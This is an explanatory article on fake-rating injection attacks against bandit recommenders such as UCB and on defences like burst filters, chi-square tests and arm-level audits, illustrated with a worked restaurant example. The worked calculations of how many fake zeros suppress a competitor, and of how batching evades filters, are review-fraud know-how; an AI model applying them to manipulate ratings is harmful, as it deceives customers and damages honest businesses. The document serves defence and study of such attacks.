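# Detecting fake feedback in recommender and bandit systems: anomaly filters and audits of individual items

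## What is fake feedback injection, and what must a defence achieve?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user, such as films, restaurants, adverts or products. Many of these systems learn while they run, by recording users' clicks, ratings or reviews and using them in later choices. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to the data the system uses, and someone with a stake in the result, such as the owner of a restaurant or of its rival, has a reason to add false data. In fake feedback injection, the attacker submits fabricated records that look like ordinary ones but does not alter other users' records.

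Researchers and platforms have proposed filters for sudden runs of low ratings, statistical audits of individual items, comparisons with feedback known to be genuine, detectors of fake accounts, and learning rules that give suspicious records less weight. All of these can also penalise honest users. A defence that catches most fakes but suppresses feedback from many real customers may be worse than none, so any assessment has to measure both effects.

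### A bandit that recommends restaurants

Most of the theory concerns bandit algorithms. The name comes from a gambler who must choose among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The food delivery company DoorDash explains this in an account of its recommender, which uses a bandit to decide which types of cuisine to show a customer. Each option is an arm. In every round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward for that arm only, so it has to divide its rounds between the arm that looks best so far and arms it knows little about. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) describes regret as the opportunity cost of sending traffic to the worse variants in a product test.

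Take an app with ten restaurants. A round begins when a user opens the app and sees one restaurant at the top, and it ends with a reward between 0 (no interest, or the lowest rating) and 1 (a click, or the highest rating). The total number of rounds is the horizon, T. A common rule for choosing the restaurant is UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which computes an index for every arm and shows the arm with the highest one:

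index = average + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here t is the current round, N is the number of records on the arm, log is the natural logarithm, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always large enough. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm gains records and grows slowly with t, so the algorithm eventually retries an arm with few records.

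Suppose that at round 20,000 a fairly new restaurant has 346 records averaging 0.7, and an established one has 10,000 records averaging 0.5. The new restaurant has a bonus of about 0.25 and an index of 0.95, while the established one has a bonus of 0.05 and an index of 0.55. UCB therefore shows the new restaurant, which is the right choice if none of the records are fake.

### Injection and reward poisoning

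Early studies of attacks on bandits gave the attacker a different kind of access. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied reward poisoning, in which the algorithm picks an arm, the world produces a genuine reward, and the attacker changes that reward before the algorithm receives it. This fits an intruder inside the pipeline that joins clicks to recommendations, and Jun and colleagues had large industrial pipelines in mind. They proved that the attacker can make UCB choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

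A restaurateur with a few dozen fake accounts has no such access. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model closer to review fraud. The attacker may add a limited number of (arm, reward) pairs to the algorithm's history but can't change genuine records. Every fake reward must lie within the valid range, such as one to five stars. The attacker can choose any arm, whether or not the app has just shown it. The algorithm treats a fake pair like a real one, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to N and moves t forward. As before, the attack succeeds if the algorithm picks the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker's cost is the sum, over all fakes, of the distance between the fake reward and the true mean of its arm, and it must grow more slowly than T.

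Unlike a poisoner, an injector cannot alter genuine feedback or submit rewards outside the scale, but it can submit records on any arm at any time. Injection also inflates the count N, which poisoning leaves correct because every altered reward belongs to a real visit. The larger N shrinks UCB's bonus while the fake rewards distort the average, so UCB ends up with a false estimate and too little uncertainty about it. A guarantee proved for a poisoned bandit therefore does not carry over to an injected one without further argument.

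Attacks under the two models also leave different traces. A poisoned reward comes from a real customer who saw a real recommendation, so a check on that customer's account would find nothing wrong. An injected record is an extra record, and on most platforms it needs an account behind it. Zeng and colleagues, however, model the history as pairs with no accounts attached, so their results provide no evidence about how well a detector of fake users would work.

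### Why UCB does not return to a suppressed arm

The attack of Zeng and colleagues suppresses the target arm's competitors. The attacker submits the lowest possible ratings for each competitor until its average lies well below the target's, and UCB then stops showing it. Recommendations no longer bring in the genuine ratings that would correct the competitor's average, so it stays where the fake ratings left it.

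Only the bonus can still change, and it grows slowly. Between round 20,000 and round one million, log t rises from 9.9 to 13.8, so the bonus, which is proportional to the square root of log t, grows by about 18%. If the fake feedback has opened a gap wider than that growth can close, the competitor does not reappear within the horizon.

Zeng and colleagues make this precise. The attacker chooses a parameter δ0 and pushes the competitor's average below a cautious estimate of the target's by at least 3σδ0. On an arm with N records, the bonus reaches 3σδ0 only when log t equals Nδ0², so with high probability UCB will not select the arm again before round exp(Nδ0²). Doubling N squares this round number. An attacker who waits until the competitor has log T / δ0² records and then attacks once does not need to attack that arm again before the horizon T.

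Some algorithms keep exploring regardless of the average ratings. The simplest, ε-greedy, picks a random arm in a small share of rounds, so a suppressed restaurant still receives some genuine ratings. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues show that the attacker can still succeed by adding enough extra fake ratings in advance to outweigh the genuine ones that random exploration will bring.

Customers may also find the restaurant on their own and rate it. The paper concedes in a remark that such unsolicited feedback dilutes the fakes. The amount will vary widely between platforms, and it may be close to nothing for items that people find only through recommendations.

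### The MovieLens experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Ten films served as arms, with rewards simulated from their real rating distributions, and UCB ran for a million rounds. Over 20 runs, UCB picked the target film in 99.68% of rounds. When the attacker injected the same amount of fake feedback at random times, the figure was 0.02%.

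Both cases used the same budget, so the difference in damage came from the timing and placement of the fake feedback. A platform that monitors only the total volume of suspicious feedback would measure about the same amount in a harmless case as in a ruinous one.

A further test on synthetic data used Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. The ten arms had true means from 0.9 down to 0.45, and the target was the worst of them. After an average of 17.65 fake records in total, about two for each competitor, the algorithm picked the target in 99.99% of a million rounds. The rewards had very little noise (σ = 0.05), so a handful of records was enough to settle the algorithm's estimate of an arm's mean. Few platforms have feedback that clean, but the result shows that an attack can succeed without a visible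 flood of ratings.

In all of these runs, the algorithm accepted every record, and Zeng and colleagues list anomaly detection, adaptive filtering and arm-level auditing among the things their framework leaves out. The figures therefore measure how much an undefended learner loses, but not how well the attack would work against even a crude filter.

### A worked example

The two restaurants above show the size of the problem on noisier data. The established restaurant, with 10,000 genuine records averaging 0.5, is the target. The newcomer, with 346 genuine records averaging 0.7, is a competitor the attacker wants to suppress. Let T be one million, σ = 0.5 and δ0 = 0.2, with ten arms and a permitted failure probability δ of 0.05.

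The attacker first waits until the competitor has log T / δ0² = 13.8 / 0.04 records, which rounds up to 346. Next comes the level to which its average must fall. Zeng and colleagues subtract two margins from the target's average:

threshold = target's average − 2β(N) − 3σδ0

The quantity β(N), which they take from Jun and colleagues, bounds how far an average of N genuine rewards is likely to stray from the true mean:

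β(N) = √( (2σ² / N) · log(π²KN² / 3δ) )

K is the number of arms. For the target's 10,000 records β is 0.0353, and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.071 − 0.3 = 0.129. The number of zero ratings that brings the competitor down to that level is

(0.7 − 0.129) / (0.129 − 0) × 346 ≈ 1,526

The competitor now has 1,872 records, of which some 82% are fake, and an average of 0.13.

This number is sufficient, but an attacker could succeed with fewer. The proof allows for the bonus of an arm with 346 records, but after the attack the arm has 1,872 records and a much smaller bonus. Solving the UCB index directly, with the same margin for error on the target's average, gives roughly 620 zeros, or 64% of the arm's records. An audit that can only just detect an attack at 82% could therefore miss one at 64%.

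The formula can also fail to give an answer. If the target had only 346 records, β would be 0.16 and the threshold would be negative, but valid ratings cannot bring an average below zero. With these settings, the target needs about a thousand records before the formula gives a number. Until then, the attacker has to wait, or choose a smaller δ0 and let the competitor gather more records first.

Unsolicited ratings dilute the fakes slowly in this example. After all 1,526 fakes, the competitor would need nearly 1,900 more genuine ratings at its old average of 0.7 to overtake the target, even at round one million, when its bonus is largest.

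A batch of 1,526 zeros in a single round would be conspicuous, so Zeng and colleagues describe a periodic version of the attack. The attacker submits the same total number of fakes in small batches, waiting between them for a time that should keep the competitor from being shown. But the waiting time is calculated on the assumption that each batch leaves the competitor's index below the target's. In this example, a first batch of five zeros only lowers the competitor's average from 0.70 to 0.69, so UCB would go on showing the restaurant and collecting honest ratings. To suppress it at round 20,000, the attacker needs either about 320 zeros at the start, after which small batches are easier to sustain, or a supply of fakes that arrives faster than the genuine ratings.

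### Fake history from before the launch

Platforms often start a bandit with a log of past feedback, which researchers call a warm start. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker who can add fakes to that log before launch but can do nothing afterwards. The fakes must again be valid records, and the attacker's effort is now measured by their number.

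Suppression is limited in this setting because no average can fall below the bottom of the scale, which the restaurant example does not show. If the target's true value is close to the bottom, pushing the competitors down opens hardly any gap, so the attacker has to raise the target's average as well. Zeng and colleagues prove that for such targets, the successful attacks on UCB that need the fewest fakes use about two thirds of them to give the target top ratings.

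The two-thirds share follows from how the numbers of favourable and low fake ratings depend on ρ, the height to which the attacker lifts the target's average. Genuine ratings keep arriving after launch and dilute the favourable fakes, so holding the average up until the end takes a number of favourable fakes proportional to Tρ. When ρ is higher, each competitor can have a larger UCB bonus and still rank below the target, so the number of low ratings needed falls as 1/ρ². The sum of a term that grows as ρ and a term that falls as 1/ρ² is smallest when the first is exactly twice the second, so the attacker needs the fewest fakes when two-thirds of them are favourable.

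For ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the leading term of their formula is about 124,000 fakes, made up of about 82,000 top ratings for the target and 41,000 bottom ratings spread over the nine other arms. The attack needs this many because the target is nearly worthless and the attacker wants it shown in every round. In their MovieLens simulation, the target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 favourable ratings out of 669, and the log held five clean records per film. UCB picked *Glitter* in every live round of every run.

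When the target's value is well above the bottom, the attack again relies almost entirely on suppressing other items, and the construction places only one fake on the target. An alarm that reacts only to low ratings therefore covers this ordinary case, but it misses most of the fakes when someone promotes a very bad item. Such promotion is not unusual, and Zeng and colleagues point to Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five stars. Their theorem, however, assumes a small clean log and a learner that treats everything in the log as genuine. They leave discounting, filtering and auditing the log to future work, as the 2025 paper did for live feedback.

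The result for promoting a target differs from that in the older model. Jun and colleagues dismissed pushing the target up because the attacker would have to alter its reward again each time the algorithm picked it, which in a successful attack is almost every round. An injected five-star record stays in the target's average and keeps raising it, though by less and less over time.

| | Reward poisoning | Injection during operation | Injection before launch |
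|---|---|---|---|
| Studied by | Jun and colleagues (2018) | Zeng and colleagues (2025) | Zeng and colleagues (2026) |
| What the attacker does | alters the genuine reward of the arm just chosen | adds fake records on any arm | adds fake records on any arm to the starting log |
| Size of each false reward | unlimited | within the valid scale | within the valid scale |
| Measure of cost | sum of the alterations | sum of the distances between fake rewards and true means | number of fake records |
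| Cheapest known tactic against UCB | push competitors down | push competitors down | push competitors down; near the bottom of the scale, also lift the target |

### What a defence has to get right

Three measures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of fake records it flags. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine records it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are fake. The same measures apply to accounts.

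Suppose a platform holds a million records, of which 2% are fake, and runs a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The detector catches 18,000 of the 20,000 fakes but also rejects 49,000 of the 980,000 genuine records. Precision is 18,000 out of 67,000, or 27%, so nearly three of every four records it rejects came from honest users.

Precision is low because fakes are rare, and improving the detection rate barely helps. A detector that caught every fake would have a precision of 29%. Cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise precision to 79%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Alongside the detection rate,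 a platform most needs to know a detector's false rejection rate and how common fakes were in the test data.

With bandits, a filter's benefit is not proportional to its detection rate. In the restaurant example, a filter that removes half of the 1,526 zeros achieves nothing, because the competitor's index stays below the target's all the way to round one million. A filter that removes 90% leaves 153 zeros, and at round 20,000 the competitor's index is back at 0.70, above the target's 0.55. UCB then shows the competitor again, and genuine ratings correct the remaining damage. For the competitor to overtake the target by that round, the filter must remove about four fifths of the zeros. An attacker who knows the detection rate can compensate by sending more fakes, so the platform should use the rate to estimate how many more the attack would need. If the filter catches 90%, the attacker needs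 about ten times as many fakes, provided they cannot learn which ones get through.

Detectors also differ in whether they examine a record, an account or an arm. A single record contains little evidence of an attack in the injection model, since every fake is a valid rating and plenty of real diners leave the lowest score. A record-level filter can mostly use only the rating's timing and the ratings around it, such as when a zero arrives among hundreds of others. An account-level detector looks at everything one user has submitted. It has more evidence if the attacker reuses accounts across all nine competitors than if each account posts one rating and is never used again. An arm-level audit takes all the feedback on one restaurant together, and at that level the attack has a large effect, lowering the average from 0.70 to 0.13.

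When a platform audits arms instead of records, the rare thing it must find is an attacked arm rather than a fake record. On the attacked restaurant, 82% of the records are fake, and the detector from the example above, run on that arm alone, would flag 1,373 fake records and 17 genuine ones, a precision of 99%. But the platform does not know in advance which restaurants are under attack. If nine of 10,000 restaurants were attacked, an audit that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would report about eight attacked restaurants and 500 untouched ones.

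## Does filtering bursts of low ratings work?

The simplest arm-level audit checks when an item's ratings arrived. Fake ratings often come close together and carry the same score, because whoever pays for them wants a quick result. A burst filter searches each item's history for such clusters. *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems* (Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2006) sets out the method for collaborative filtering, in which a system predicts a user's taste from the ratings of similar users. The attacks in this literature inject fake feedback through fake user profiles, but they target a different kind of learner, and none of the detection rates below come from a bandit.

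### How a burst filter works

The filter sorts an item's ratings by time and cuts them into windows. Zhang and colleagues use windows of k consecutive ratings that do not overlap, and compute the average and the entropy of each. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread:

entropy = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the window's ratings with score s. Ten ratings spread evenly over five stars have an entropy of 2.3 bits, and ten one-star ratings have zero. A flood of top ratings on a film that already averages 4.6 can raise the average by only 0.4, but it reduces the entropy to zero, so using both statistics catches attacks that the average alone would miss.

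Windows with a fixed number of ratings don't measure volume. *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, by Lathia, Hailes and Capra, instead groups Netflix ratings by calendar week. Its monitor flags an item when three conditions hold in the same week: the item receives more ratings than the average item, its score for the week is an outlier among items, and that score is nearly two stars from its past average. The monitor therefore doesn't flag a popular film just for having a busy week, or an obscure one just for getting two bad ratings.

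Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems*, compare the whole distribution of scores. For each calendar window they count the ones, twos, threes, fours and fives, do the same for all the item's ratings outside the window, and compute

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts assume that the window and the rest of the ratings have the same mix of scores. With five possible scores, χ² exceeds 9.488 by chance in about 5% of untouched windows. In the paper's worked example, χ² is 19.5 for one month of a film's ratings, so the filter flags both the month and the film.

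Once a window is flagged, the platform can delete its ratings, hold them for review, or display them but exclude them from the average. Each option also affects the genuine ratings in that window. For this reason, *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems based on credibility of group users* describes a second stage. After locating a suspicious stretch of an item's ratings, the method analyses the profiles behind them and releases genuine profiles that it had misjudged.

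### Choosing the window

Suppose 70% of the people who see an item click on it, and an attacker adds 50 zeros in a row. A window covering exactly those 50 records has an average of 0 instead of 0.7, almost 11 standard deviations below normal. In a window of 500 records, the same zeros lower the average only to 0.63, or 3.4 standard deviations below normal. A window of five zeros is also only 3.4 standard deviations below normal, because an average of five records varies so much, and about one in 400 windows of five genuine records would be all zeros. The best window is therefore about as long as the burst, but the platform does not know how long the burst is.

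Zhang and colleagues derive the optimal window size when the number of attack profiles is known, and offer a heuristic that adapts the window when it isn't. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*, object that the procedure still requires assuming what share of the ratings that arrive during the attack are fake, which no real platform can know.

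The 2014 paper by Gao and colleagues uses one window length for every item. They tried lengths from 5 to 50 days and chose 15, where the items' average χ² values differed least. The 2015 method by Gao and colleagues varies the window length. It measures the gaps between successive ratings and cuts the series where the gaps change, so a dense run of ratings becomes its own window. A parameter k, unrelated to the window size above, controls how finely it cuts.

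Finer settings of that parameter catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. The tests used MovieLens films with at least 20 ratings, and fake accounts equal to 1% of users (nine or ten accounts). The finest setting caught more than 85% of attacks with low ratings and wrongly flagged about 5.6% of normal windows. The coarsest setting caught less than 60% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 3.7% of normal windows. Attacks with high ratings were harder to find at both settings.

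### What the tests measured

The best side-by-side figures come from the same 2015 paper. It compares the methods on 618 MovieLens films with at least 500 ratings each, the same selection Zhang and colleagues had used. Entropy detected 42% of attacks with 20 fake low ratings, and still less than 60% with 200. The dynamic windows detected more than 90% in most cases, but they also raised false alarms on about 10% of normal windows, compared with less than 4% for the older methods.

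With fake high ratings, the average detected attacks less reliably as they grew, and it caught fewer than half of the attacks with more than 200 fake ratings. A likely reason is that a large attack fills many windows, which shifts the item's overall average and widens the range of variation treated as normal, so no single window stands out. A filter can have this problem if it computes its baseline from the item's whole history, including the attack.

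A false alarm rate per window also understates how often clean items are flagged. If windows are independent, an item with twelve clean windows has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at a 4% rate, and a 72% chance at a 10% rate. The 2014 paper incorrectly treats a χ² value above the 5% boundary as a 95% probability that the window was attacked, but the 5% is the share of clean windows that cross the boundary. With that 5% false alarm rate, if one window in a thousand is attacked and the filter catches 80% of those, fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection.

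Lathia and colleagues report a recall (detection rate) near 99% and a precision near 70% for their item monitor when many fake accounts rate the same item. Every test week contained an attack, which inflates the precision. They also report that their defences raised no false alarms on the data before they injected attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 70%. They did not know which of the original Netflix ratings were honest, so a "false" alarm might have been a real attack. They favoured recall for that reason. The same doubt applies to MovieLens, where researchers count every original rating as genuine.

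In the 2014 tests, long-lived films that divided their audience, with many ratings at both ends of the scale, produced more false alarms than other types. Low-rating attacks were easier to see on films that most people liked. A new restaurant with devoted fans and determined critics would presumably also produce more false alarms.

Both papers by Gao and colleagues also tested the easy case, in which all the fakes arrive within a short period. Even then, the 2014 method needed more than 15 fakes to reach a detection rate of around 80%, and did poorly with fewer than ten. Gao and colleagues play this down, arguing that so few ratings cannot change a recommendation list. That may hold for collaborative filtering on MovieLens, but not for every bandit. In the low-noise test of Thompson sampling by Zeng and colleagues, about two fakes per competitor were enough to change the recommendation.

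### The restaurant under attack

In the running example, an attacker suppresses a restaurant with 346 genuine records averaging 0.7 by adding 1,526 zeros. Suppose every record is a click (1) or no click (0), and the filter uses windows of 100 records. If the zeros arrive at once, they fill 15 windows. Each of these windows has an average about 15 standard deviations below normal and an entropy of zero, so any of the filters above would flag it.

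If the same zeros arrive in batches of ten, each in a window with 90 genuine records, every window looks ordinary. Its average is 0.63, about 1.5 standard deviations below the clean average, and roughly one clean window in fifteen is at least that low. Entropy rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.95 bits, because the zeros make the mix of ratings more even.

At that level of dilution, however, the attack fails because the restaurant's average drifts towards 0.63, still above the target's 0.5. To bring the average down to 0.13, the fakes must far outnumber the genuine records, which then no longer mask them. Once UCB stops showing the restaurant, hardly any genuine records arrive. Ten zeros in an otherwise empty week give a χ² of about 22, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for two possible scores.

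A filter that requires more ratings than the average item receives, like that of Lathia and colleagues, would miss a batch of ten records on any platform where the average is above ten. Without that condition, the filter would flag the batch, but it would also flag low ratings from a handful of unhappy customers in a quiet week.

The same paper found that fakes spread over more weeks did less damage, probably because more honest ratings arrived in the meantime. A bandit loses much of that protection once it stops showing the attacked arm. Results on slow attacks against collaborative filtering may therefore understate the damage such attacks do to bandits.

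One response is to merge small windows that each look mildly suspicious into longer intervals. *Abnormal Item Detection Based on Time Window Merging for Recommender Systems* does this, then examines how many extreme ratings each interval contains and how closely they follow one another. According to its abstract, the method has a high detection rate and few false alarms on MovieLens. It merges only windows that already look suspicious, so it would not help with windows like the diluted ones above. Cumulative tests avoid this limit because they add up small deviations over an arm's whole history.

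Zeng and colleagues designed their periodic attack with such filters in mind. In their MovieLens experiment, the attack added at most ten fakes per arm at a time and succeeded as often as injecting them all at once. But they ran no filter, so the result does not show that small batches escape detection.

They also say that the fake scores need not be identical. A more natural mixture of scores would defeat a filter that flags low entropy, but the attacker would need more fakes. In the restaurant example, if one fake in twenty were a 1 instead of a 0, the attacker would need about 2,500 fakes by their formula, instead of 1,526. A filter that the attacker can evade may still be worth running if evading it takes this many more fakes.

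### When the low ratings are honest

All of these methods treat a sudden change in an item's ratings as evidence of fraud, but the item may have got worse. A restaurant that changes its chef or makes customers ill will quickly collect low ratings, and those ratings are the most important ones for a recommender to use.

Bursts of low ratings come from several kinds of people. In July 2022 the New York Times reported that restaurants in several American cities had received bursts of one-star Google reviews from people who had never eaten there, followed by demands for gift cards. The filters were built to catch this kind of attack. In April 2019, owners of older Borderlands games posted negative reviews on Steam, a shop for PC games, after the publisher announced that the next game in the series would be sold first at a rival shop. They were real customers, but their complaint was not about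 the games they were rating. This kind of protest is called review bombing.

Other surges concern the product itself. In May 2024, players of Helldivers 2 left more than 200,000 negative reviews on Steam after Sony said they would have to link a PlayStation account, which was not available in many countries. Sony dropped the requirement within days. In January 2021, users of the trading app Robinhood gave it one star after it restricted purchases of GameStop shares. The Verge reported that Google removed at least 100,000 of these reviews from its app store. Google cited its rules against coordinated or inorganic reviews. Many of the reviewers were presumably customers with a serious grievance, who posted on the same day because the restriction affected them all that day.

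An average, an entropy or a χ² value would show much the same pattern in all four cases. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as proof of purchase, the text of the reviews, or knowledge of what happened that week.

Waiting can sometimes help distinguish a brief protest from a lasting fall in quality, because ratings recover once a protest ends. If they stay low, the filter must be able to accept the new level as normal. The site-wide activity monitor of Lathia and colleagues does not update its running average when it raises an alarm, so that an attacker cannot gradually retrain it. Applied to one restaurant's score, the same rule would treat a permanent decline as an ongoing attack, and the recommender would keep sending customers there because of the old ratings.

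### How platforms handle surges

Valve, which operates Steam, announced its policy in March 2019 in *User Reviews Revisited*. An automatic tool monitors every game for unusual review activity and alerts a team of employees, but it does not identify the cause. If the team decides that the surge is "off-topic", meaning unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, Valve marks the period and excludes all reviews from that period from the game's score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to have them counted. Valve applied the policy to the Borderlands surge within weeks.

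The exclusion covers every review posted in the marked period, including those about the game itself. Valve accepted that loss because, according to its data, such surges are short and the score remains accurate without them. After some debate, it also classified complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic, although it acknowledged that some players care about both.

Before the launch, Valve ran the tool on Steam's past reviews and said that only a small number of the anomalies it found were off-topic surges. A filter that deleted every burst would therefore have removed mostly reviews that Valve wanted to count. This is better evidence about honest bursts than the MovieLens experiments, although Valve published no error rates.

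In August 2025 Valve began calculating separate review scores by language for games with enough reviews. A burst of low ratings over a poor translation or an event in one country now mainly affects the score for readers of the language concerned. This limits the burst's effect without anyone having to judge whether the ratings are honest.

Yelp, a review site for local businesses, can instead put up an alert and temporarily stop accepting new reviews, positive or negative, when a business is in the news and people who have never been there start to post. This stops the burst but also blocks reviews from real customers, who may have the most useful things to report during a food-safety scare.

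### Legal limits on removing negative reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since 21 October 2024, restricts how businesses suppress reviews of the products they sell. A business may not imply that the reviews it displays are most or all of those it received if it withholds some because of their low rating or negative sentiment. It may withhold reviews for reasons that it applies equally to all reviews regardless of sentiment, for example because it reasonably believes a review is fake or because a review is wholly unrelated to the products it offers.

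The FTC had already acted against a filter that applied only to low scores. In January 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews and held back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. The problem was that the retailer held only the negative reviews and never released them, not that it held reviews for inspection.

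In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has applied to reviews since 6 April 2025. It bans publishing reviews in a misleading way, for example by removing or failing to publish negative reviews while publishing positive ones, or the reverse. The ban also covers information derived from reviews, such as an overall star rating, so a platform that leaves reviews visible but drops them from the score could still violate it. But the Act also requires businesses to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake reviews.

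A filter that reacts only to bursts of low ratings is therefore hard to defend under either regime. It is triggered by the scores themselves, and a burst alone may not support a reasonable belief that any particular review is fake. A safer design applies the same test to bursts of high ratings, uses the flag to start an investigation, and tells users when the platform has left reviews out of a score. Testing for both kinds of burst also protects better against fraud, since it covers attacks that promote an item.

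## Can tampering be seen in the rewards of a single arm?

Burst filters compare one stretch of time with another, so an attacker can try to evade them by spreading the fakes thinly over time. A test that counts records and ignores dates prevents this. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) propose such a test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. It tracks an arm's average reward from the first record and raises an alarm when the average has moved further than chance allows. They adapted it from homogeneity tests, which hydrologists have used to check whether rainfall records all follow the same distribution. They designed it for reward poisoning and did not try it on injected records.

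### How the test works

After each record on an arm, the platform computes the arm's average so far and draws an interval around it, from average − β(n) to average + β(n). The margin is the one that the attacker in the worked example used to allow for chance:

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / 3δ) )

In this formula, n is the number of records on the arm, N is now the number of arms, and δ is the false-alarm probability the platform will accept. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.80 after one record, 0.28 after 100, 0.16 after 346 and 0.035 after 10,000.

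The test raises an alarm when the intervals drawn so far for an arm no longer share a point. As long as they share at least one, a single unchanging mean could explain the arm's whole history. The platform only has to store two numbers per arm, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, and check whether the first has reached the second.

### Why false alarms are rare on an unchanged arm

Suppose the rewards are independent and the arm's true mean stays the same. The probability that an average of n rewards misses the true mean by β(n) or more is then at most

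2 · exp(−nβ(n)² / 2σ²) = 6δ / (π²Nn²)

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the probability that one arm's average ever strays this far is at most δ/N. The probability that this happens for any of the N arms is therefore at most δ. If it never happens, all of an arm's intervals contain its true mean, so they share that point and there is no alarm.

The 5% therefore covers every check on every arm for the whole run, whereas a burst filter's error rate applies to each window. Adding arms widens the margin only slightly, because N appears only inside the logarithm. With 10,000 arms instead of ten, the margin after 346 records rises from 0.16 to 0.19.

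The guarantee depends on σ. If the platform sets σ too low, honest feedback will set off the alarm more often than the guarantee allows. Setting σ = 0.5 is safe, but it makes the test slow when the feedback is less noisy than that.

### The restaurant under attack

In the running example, the attacker adds 1,526 zeros to a restaurant with 346 genuine records averaging 0.7. Just before the attack, the lower end of the restaurant's interval is 0.7 − 0.162 = 0.538. After 245 zeros, the average is 0.410 and the margin is 0.128, so the upper end falls just below 0.538 and triggers the alarm. These figures are calculated from the formula with ten arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, not taken from a published experiment.

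The alarm goes off after 16% of the planned fakes, before UCB stops showing the restaurant, which at round 20,000 takes about 320 zeros. The alarm gives much less warning on a platform with 10,000 arms, where it goes off only after 313 zeros.

Spreading the zeros over a year instead of an hour makes no difference to the alarm, but honest ratings that arrive between them matter because they keep the average up. If honest ratings average 0.7 and one arrives with each zero, the alarm sounds after about 450 zeros. If nine arrive with each zero, the alarm will probably never sound, but the zeros are then too diluted to suppress the restaurant.

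Whatever mixture of fake scores the attacker uses, they cannot hide this restaurant for long without setting off the alarm. As long as the test raises no alarm, the restaurant's average is above 0.538 − β(n). From about the fourteenth round onwards, UCB adds a bonus larger than β(n), so the restaurant's index stays above 0.538. The target averages 0.5, and its bonus shrinks as it gains records. Once it has about 22,000 records, UCB picks the suppressed restaurant again, even at round one million. The attacker could also try to raise the target's average with fake top ratings, but the same test monitors the target.

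### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in their main result, but start from the interval around an arm's first reward. Let r be the first reward observed on the first arm that UCB tries, let μ be the target's true mean, and let g = r − μ − β(1). If g is positive and the test stays silent, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ UCB picks the target no more often than the largest of three numbers:

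3C / g,  81σ² log T / g²,  (π²N / 3δ)^(2/5)

C is the total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards. If C grows more slowly than the horizon T, all three numbers do too, and the attack fails. An attacker who wants to keep C low without triggering the alarm must therefore give up most of the target's selections.

A bound on the detection rate follows. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Over a long enough horizon, the test detects it with a probability of at least about

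1 − ε − P(r ≤ μ + β(1) + Δ₀)

where Δ₀ is any small positive number. The last term is the chance that the first reward was too low for the argument to work. It is small when the first arm is much better than the target, and can be close to 1 when the two are similar. The paper proves a similar result for ε-greedy, with an allowance for the rounds in which that algorithm picks an arm at random.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, these theorems often don't apply. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) equals 3.6σ, which is 1.80 when σ = 0.5. Two rewards on this scale can differ by at most 1, so g is never positive in that case. The condition can hold only if σ is below about 0.28, so it fails for clicks on an arm that about half its viewers click.

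The restaurant calculation avoids this problem because it starts from an interval drawn after 346 records, when the margin is much smaller, but it relies on those records being genuine. To protect an arm that is 0.2 better than the target, the platform needs about 216 genuine records, the number at which β(n) falls below 0.2.

The protection also depends on the bandit algorithm. Wang and colleagues construct one that learns well on honest data but behaves differently when it receives particular sequences of rewards. An attacker can feed it those sequences without setting off the alarm, and almost always succeeds. Nobody would deploy this algorithm, but it shows that no guarantee covers every good learner. The paper extends its guarantee, with a stricter condition on r, to algorithms such as UCB, whose regret stays low whenever every arm's average stays close to its true mean. It places Thompson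 sampling only in a broader class, for which it shows that the guarantee can fail.

### The simulations

The experiments used 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000 rounds, with 20 repetitions of each. Rewards followed a normal distribution with σ = 0.1, and the arms' true means came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. δ was 0.05. The attack was Jun and colleagues' reward poisoning method. The gap between the first arm and the target ranged from β(1)/8 to 64β(1).

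Wang and colleagues report that the test detected this attack with high probability, and that the number of arms and rounds made almost no difference. They plot the detection rates but don't give exact figures. When the attack targeted UCB, the test usually detected it soon after the algorithm had tried every arm once. Detection times varied more with ε-greedy. In these runs, ε-greedy with ten arms chose at random for the first 5,000 rounds, so the attacker made smaller changes.

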